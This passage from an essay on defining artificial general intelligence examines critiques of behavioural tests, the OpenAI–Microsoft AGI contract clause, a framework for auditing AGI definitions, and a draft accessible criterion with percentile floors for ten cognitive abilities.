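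Will Conner similarly wrote that a generally intelligent system plausibly must be able to form new goals when its situation changes and adapt as it pursues them. The oracle example shows at most that something can be intelligent without doing this, not that it can be *generally* intelligent. Hawking is a poor counterexample too, since he had a body and set his own goals.

Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. A big enough table, with a suitable reply stored for every way a conversation could have gone so far, could answer anything typed on a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. No one could build such a table. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be $10^{100}$ possible hundred-word conversations, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says his point is that good answers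 don't *logically* guarantee intelligence. He is right about that, but he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, which assumes that language models are unintelligent.

His other argument is better. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but a glance wouldn't be enough if the shopper knew that many people had been making very good imitation apples. In the same way, an essay is good evidence that an unaided person understands its subject, but weaker evidence that a machine trained on millions of essays does. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, likewise calls the symmetry between human minds and language models fictitious. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse those who announce AGI of confusing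 success at individual, often well-known tasks with intelligence as a whole.

These criticisms were more convincing in February than they are now. They are strongest when a machine might be reproducing material from its training. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's hidden games doesn't rebut Maudlin's logical point, but familiarity is a less plausible explanation for that success than for an exam result, even if OpenAI trained on similar games.

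Two other papers doubt that the question has a yes-or-no answer. *Turing cycles* (2026) treats human-level intelligence as a mix of different abilities, so machines have it in one sense and lack it in another. It also criticizes the *Nature* article for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any single scale for it would require arbitrary choices. A machine may be superhuman at one thing and worse than most people at another, and may even combine brilliant insights with bizarre mistakes in the same subject.

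That seems the most accurate description of Astra on the available evidence. It is also useless to anyone whose contract says "until AGI".

### When money depends on the answer

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that they had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

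Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but it also depends on prices, costs and competitors. If three companies built equally intelligent machines, competition might keep all of them from ever making $100 billion. A company with a monopoly on a narrow but indispensable program might make that much even if the program had no general intelligence. The words "could generate" also make the test a forecast, which the parties can dispute.

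OpenAI and Microsoft had reasons to want different answers. Under the original partnership, the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, as *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* explains. Under the 2025 terms, it would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Those payments were 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so for every $10 billion OpenAI earned after a verdict that AGI had arrived, it would have kept $2 billion that otherwise went to Microsoft. This conflict of interest is presumably why the 2025 agreement gave the decision to a panel of experts, which iClarified (2026) describes as independent.

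A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest but doesn't produce evidence. If the clause had survived until September, the experts might have had to rule on Astra before anyone had run most of the tests in the table above. Their ruling could also have depended on who was appointed, since people like Chen would probably have found that AGI already existed before their appointment, while people like Walsh would have wanted to compare Astra with an eight-year-old.

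In April 2026, fixed dates replaced the clause. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both take the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI condition no longer applies.

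So when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, no payment between the two companies depended on whether he was right. His interviewer at Stratechery said the definition had been a "fraught" subject for OpenAI and was finally out of the agreement. Investors didn't treat Huang's announcement as decisive either, and Roytburg's article had a headline about why the market didn't care.

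No one currently has the authority to settle the question for everyone. Metaculus will resolve its questions under its own rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which produced the most striking evidence in Astra's favour, is "not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes auditing each definition for who wrote it and what interests they have. Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest. OpenAI sells the model, Nvidia sells the chips, Forrester sells advice about both, and Marcus has a bet on his ten tasks.

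## How can a criterion be both crisp and fair?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published by J. E. Aguilera Briones in June 2026, proposes auditing each definition of AGI for who wrote it and what their interests are. The audit is part of a larger framework for judging definitions of AGI rather than supplying one. The framework is meant to assess whether a definition could serve as a public standard that people with opposing interests could use to settle whether a machine qualifies.

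### Marking the definitions

Aguilera Briones marks definitions high, partial or low on five points:

- *Testability.* Could competent people agree on whether a system meets the definition?
- *Breadth.* Does the definition fix a range of different abilities in advance, or require the system to cope with situations it wasn't prepared for?
- *Autonomy.* Is it clear whether a system that only responds to prompts can qualify? Either answer earns a high mark, and silence earns a low one.
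- *Standard.* Is it clear exactly whom or what the system has to match?
- *Stability.* Can people still compare old results with new ones after somebody revises the test?

The framework also includes an audit, which has no marks. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who announces it, whether outsiders can check it or appeal, and who may change the rules. The marks aren't added up, because a total would hide the disagreements that the framework is meant to expose.

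| Type of definition | Example | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | A composite of common claims | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Doing paid work | OpenAI's Charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| A place on a scale | *Levels of AGI* | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Matching human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | high | high | partial | high | partial |
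| Learning efficiently | Chollet and ARC-AGI | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the common argument that current systems are AGIs because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on beating people at tasks could support that conclusion, and only if everyone accepted the choice of tasks. The argument compares systems with a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but doesn't require them to match that adult on every ability. Some of the evidence, which dates from 2024 and 2025, is out of date. The negative verdict on efficient learning relied on low ARC-AGI-2 scores, but Opus 5 later did very well on that test.

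The framework's main weakness, which Aguilera Briones admits, is that one person chose the definitions, wrote the rules and gave the marks. Nobody knows whether a second marker would agree. At least one mark is debatable. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues gets "high" for testability because it draws on human tests that psychologists have standardised, but it has no fixed dataset and leaves a lot to the graders' judgement. Under the framework's own rules, that seems closer to "partial".

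The five points also leave out construct validity. Suppose someone defined AGI as matching the median adult in a pub quiz with ten fixed subjects, required only that the system answer prompts, and dated every version of the quiz. That definition could score high on all five points and still be a poor measure of intelligence. The points also don't cover whether a definition would exclude Helen Keller.

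Another objection is that the framework's author has values and interests too. Aguilera Briones replies that someone who makes measuring instruments benefits when people use them, but not from any particular reading, and that anyone can dispute the published rules. The reply is reasonable, but it will be more convincing once others have used the framework and disputed it.

### Who should choose the values?

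Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI reflects values, including in some choices that seem technical. Leaving out physical tasks puts mental work above manual work. Testing one system at a time treats intelligence as something individuals have, although a research team can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Most definitions also measure how well a machine achieves goals but not whether it can tell which goals are worth achieving, so a machine that efficiently turned the whole world into paperclips could rate very highly.

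Even a common standard requires a choice about what it is for. *Levels of AGI* is meant to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the best standard for one of these purposes may not be the best for another, and that a standard for assessing risk depends on which risks people consider most important.

One remedy is for authors to state their values openly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this is desirable but not enough. They cite research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that developed countries wrote 89% of the government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers. Explaining the choices behind an emissions figure doesn't much help a government that has no specialists to work out an alternative.

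Many countries are in a similar position with AI. According to Aguilera Briones, nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. They mostly use definitions that others wrote, and at least need to be able to examine those definitions, contest them and refuse revisions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI will affect to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence are worth pursuing. They accept that expertise is indispensable and don't propose a referendum on every question. The public could instead take part through elected representatives or through citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue and advises those in power.

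A study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal shows that formal openness isn't enough to make a process fair. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups admitted only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had work to do at home. A panel on AGI that circulated its papers as scanned images would shut out blind members in a similar way.

The public is well placed to decide what a definition is for, whom it compares machines with, and which mistakes would be worst. But voting can't make a test valid, so psychologists can then work out whether it measures what it should, such as whether a memory test measures memory.

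### A draft criterion

The abilities and much of the procedure in the draft below come from Burnell and colleagues. The draft adds a pass mark, which they chose not to set.

1. The purpose is to classify machines. A machine that meets the criterion has the breadth of mind that most adults have, and counts as an AGI. One that fails may still be intelligent in some other way. Nobody may use the criterion to classify people.
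2. The machine must have ten abilities: making sense of a situation, getting a response across, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowing the limits of its own knowledge, planning, solving problems, and understanding other people. None of these names a sense or a limb.
3. Test-takers may use any channel that carries the information they need, such as print, speech, braille, sign language, raised shapes or a text file. People and machines may have the same accommodations.
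4. The comparison group is a random sample of adults, including disabled adults, with no minimum level of education. People and machines get the same instructions, the same amount of practice and somewhere to keep notes, but no internet access. The rules limit the number of attempts instead of the number of minutes, so that someone who answers by blinking has a fair chance.
5. Specialists write several kinds of task for each ability after the developer has finished the machine. They use each task in one round of testing and then publish it.
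6. The machine must reach a floor on every ability, set so that 90% of the comparison group would reach all ten. Being brilliant at one can't make up for falling below the floor on another.
7. A named body with no financial interest in the result runs the tests, publishes its reasons and hears appeals. Its members include disabled people and ordinary citizens as well as specialists.
8. The possible verdicts are "met", "not met" and "undecided". A machine is undecided if its score on any ability is too close to the floor to call and it clearly fails none of the others.
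9. The body reviews the criterion every two years. A new version applies only to machines tested after its publication, and every verdict carries the number of the version used.

A rule with ten floors needs the eighth clause. Suppose a machine deserves to pass, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly putting it below the floor. The chance of at least one wrong result is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, so when a score is close, the body should run more tasks before it announces a result. The reviews in the ninth clause are meant to catch requirements that have aged badly, as the Loebner medal did.

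### The price of admitting nine adults in ten

The sixth clause has a large effect on how much the criterion can demand. If the ten abilities were unrelated and the floor on each were at percentile $f$, written as a fraction, the share of adults who reached all ten floors would be

$$(1 - f)^{10}$$

For this to be 90%, $f$ has to be about 0.0105. The floor on each ability would therefore be close to the 1st percentile, which 99 in 100 adults reach, since $0.99^{10}$ is about 0.90. Higher floors quickly exclude many people.

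| Floor on each ability | Adults who reach all ten, if abilities are unrelated | If every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 90% | 93% |
| 5th percentile | 60% | 75% |
| 10th percentile | 35% | 60% |
| 16th percentile | 17% | 46% |

Correlation between abilities allows a slightly higher floor, because low scores are then concentrated in fewer people. If scores are normally distributed and 90% of adults are to pass, the floor can rise only to about the 1.6th percentile with a correlation of 0.5, and to the 3rd with a correlation of 0.8. It could reach the 10th only if the abilities were perfectly correlated, in which case one test would be enough.

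Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they look for signs of brain damage, because a healthy person who takes many tests will often do badly on one. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gault (2007) published a general simulation method for estimating how many people in a population will have abnormally low scores. *Cognitive impairment indicator for the neuropsychological test batteries* uses this method with data from a Canadian study of ageing to set a threshold for impairment that allows for the low scores healthy people get.

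Real scores show a pattern similar to the table's. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* reports that 29.1% of children and adolescents scored at or below the 9th percentile on at least one of five tests. If the tests were uncorrelated, the figure would be about 38%. A correlation of roughly 0.4 between every pair of tests would explain the difference.

The choice of comparison group matters too. In *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults*, 49.2% of healthy adults with twelve years of education had at least one score at or below the 16th percentile on a similar set of tests, compared with 36.0% of those with sixteen years or more. A comparison group of only graduates would therefore raise the floors, and more than 10% of other adults would fail. Burnell and colleagues' requirement of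 secondary education would have a milder effect of the same kind.

A floor near the 1st percentile is also hard to estimate precisely. In a sample of 1,000 adults, only about ten score below it, so by chance the estimated floor could easily be anywhere from the 0.4th to the 1.6th percentile. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many people.

*Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* describes a trade-off that applies to any such floor. Raising the cut-off catches more people who are impaired but also mislabels more healthy people as impaired. For machines, a higher floor would exclude more systems with serious gaps, but more ordinary adults would also fail it.

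A criterion that most people can meet has to rely on breadth. It can require a machine to have no gap that would be very rare in a person, but it can't require much skill at any one thing. One adult in ten still fails, including many people with dementia or severe learning disabilities. Failing doesn't imply that they lack general intelligence, because under its first clause the criterion is sufficient but not necessary for AGI and must not be applied to people.

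### Trying it out

A deafblind woman who reads braille could attempt every part of the draft. In the test of making sense of a situation, she might explore a model room by touch and work out what happened there. In the test of understanding other people, she could have a conversation in tactile sign language, which she feels with her hands, instead of judging expressions in photographs.

However, the tactile tasks might be harder than the originals. To check, the body should specially recruit deafblind adults, since a random sample would contain very few, and compare their pass rate with everyone else's. With 100 deafblind participants, an estimated pass rate of 90% would be accurate to within about six points. A gap much larger than that would be a reason to look for obstacles in the tasks. It wouldn't prove that the tasks were unfair, because growing up without an accessible language can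 cause real difficulties.

The third clause has a mistake that could let a pocket calculator pass. A calculator can't read a question about how much paint a room needs, so a helper might translate the question into key presses, and the helper would then be doing nearly all the thinking. Interpreters for deafblind people raise the same issue, although a good one only passes on what each person says. The clause needs another sentence, under which the calculator would fail: *a helper may carry a message but may not solve any part of the task.* This can be checked by having the helper attempt the tasks without the test-taker. If the score hardly drops, the result should be credited to the helper.

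A chess engine can beat Magnus Carlsen and still fall below all ten floors. It would fail even on problem solving, because the tasks are new and varied, and hardly any would involve chess. A program that taught itself dozens of board games would be a harder case. If it needed a million practice games for each, it would fail on learning, because the fourth clause allows it only as much practice as a person gets.

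A text-only language model isn't disqualified by its lack of senses. But suppose the task is to work out from a photograph why a kitchen has flooded, and the model is instead told, "The tap is running and a cloth is blocking the sink." Whoever wrote that description has already made sense of the situation. The third clause must therefore also require that changing the channel does not remove the difficulty the task is meant to test. For example, the model could read a long, mostly irrelevant log of everything that moved, leaked or made a noise in the house that day, and the deafblind woman could read the same log in braille.

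A text-only model that passed under these rules would count as an AGI, a result that anyone who believes thought requires senses will reject. A model with GPT-5's published weaknesses would probably still fail, because it would store no lasting memories, while nearly every adult can remember something important from last week.

The verdict on GPT-6 Astra would be "undecided", because nobody has published results for all ten abilities. The draft treats a system's ordinary memory features as part of the system, so the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is the more relevant of its two scores. That score is good evidence about learning and problem solving, but it isn't conclusive, because the fifth clause requires several kinds of new task. It also doesn't show whether Astra can remember things for weeks or understand people it has just met.

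The floors would also let through a machine that is weak at everything. With correlations of 0.5, a machine at the 2nd percentile on all ten abilities would be just above every floor and pass. But people who are very weak in one ability are usually better at others, and only about three adults in 1,000 have an average as low as this machine's. The sixth clause should therefore add that *the machine's average must reach the 5th percentile of people's averages.* A machine that was equally good at everything would then need to be at about the 11th percentile on each ability. Between 85% and 90% of adults would pass the combined rule, so the floors might have to come down slightly to bring the pass rate back to 90%.

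The revised draft is fair to far more people than a test that requires sight, and clearer than "all the cognitive abilities humans can". But it would be expensive, because someone has to write new tasks for every round, adapt them for different channels and test thousands of people. It is also only as good as its list of abilities, and a different panel might reasonably choose a different ten.

### Is a single line worth drawing?

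One could avoid most of these difficulties by not setting a pass mark. A scale such as *Levels of AGI* replaces the single threshold with several, though each still needs a comparison group and a list of tasks. A cognitive profile is more informative than a pass mark or a scale because it shows what a machine is bad at. It is probably the best choice for researchers, who don't need a yes-or-no verdict. Burnell and colleagues would add measures of how a system tends to behave, such as how willing it is to take risks, and would try the system on the actual work before anyone relies on it.

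People who have to make a decision still need a threshold, but they needn't all use the same one. Aguilera Briones distinguishes settling disputes in public from forecasting, from agreeing on a vocabulary and from triggering precautions early. The costs of a mistake differ. If a false alarm costs $C_f$ and missing a real danger costs $C_m$, it makes sense to act when the probability of danger is greater than

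$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss would be twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1/21 probability, or about 5%, that the system qualifies. A regulator might reasonably act at that threshold, while a court deciding who owes money under a contract would want much stronger evidence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to definitions, arguing that social values should influence the choice of a definition when it could have serious social effects.

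AI companies already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities without having to decide whether a model is an AGI. OpenAI's preparedness framework and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy define levels of capability that affect whether and how the companies release a model. Such thresholds address a particular risk more directly than a definition of AGI does, since a narrow system could help someone build a weapon and a broad one might not. But they need independent judges as much as a definition of AGI does because, as Aguilera Briones notes, each company writes its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them, and the public has no say when either company certifies a result or revises the rules.

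The most radical option is to drop the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that the concept of AGI is worth rescuing, but leave open whether to redefine or discard it. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace it with superhuman adaptable intelligence. They think a useful goal must be achievable, consistent with its own name and possible to assess, and that each of the main definitions of AGI fails at least one of these requirements. Their verdicts also depend on judgement. Their table of failures lists OpenAI's definition twice, once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess, though they say some definitions fail in several ways.

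They also argue that specialists will usually beat generalists, so different AIs should predict protein structures and fold laundry. This is a good argument against requiring a machine to be the best at everything, but a much weaker one against the draft, which requires a little skill across a wide range and lets specialists remain better at their own work. Their replacement still involves hard choices about which new tasks are useful enough to test.

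Dropping the term AGI works well when something more precise can replace it. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced it with dates, and a company deciding whether to buy a system can ask whether the system does the accounts correctly. Dropping the term works less well for people who want to know whether a machine has a mind as broad as a person's. They could use another name for such a mind, but they would still have to decide which abilities count, how much of each is enough, and who judges.
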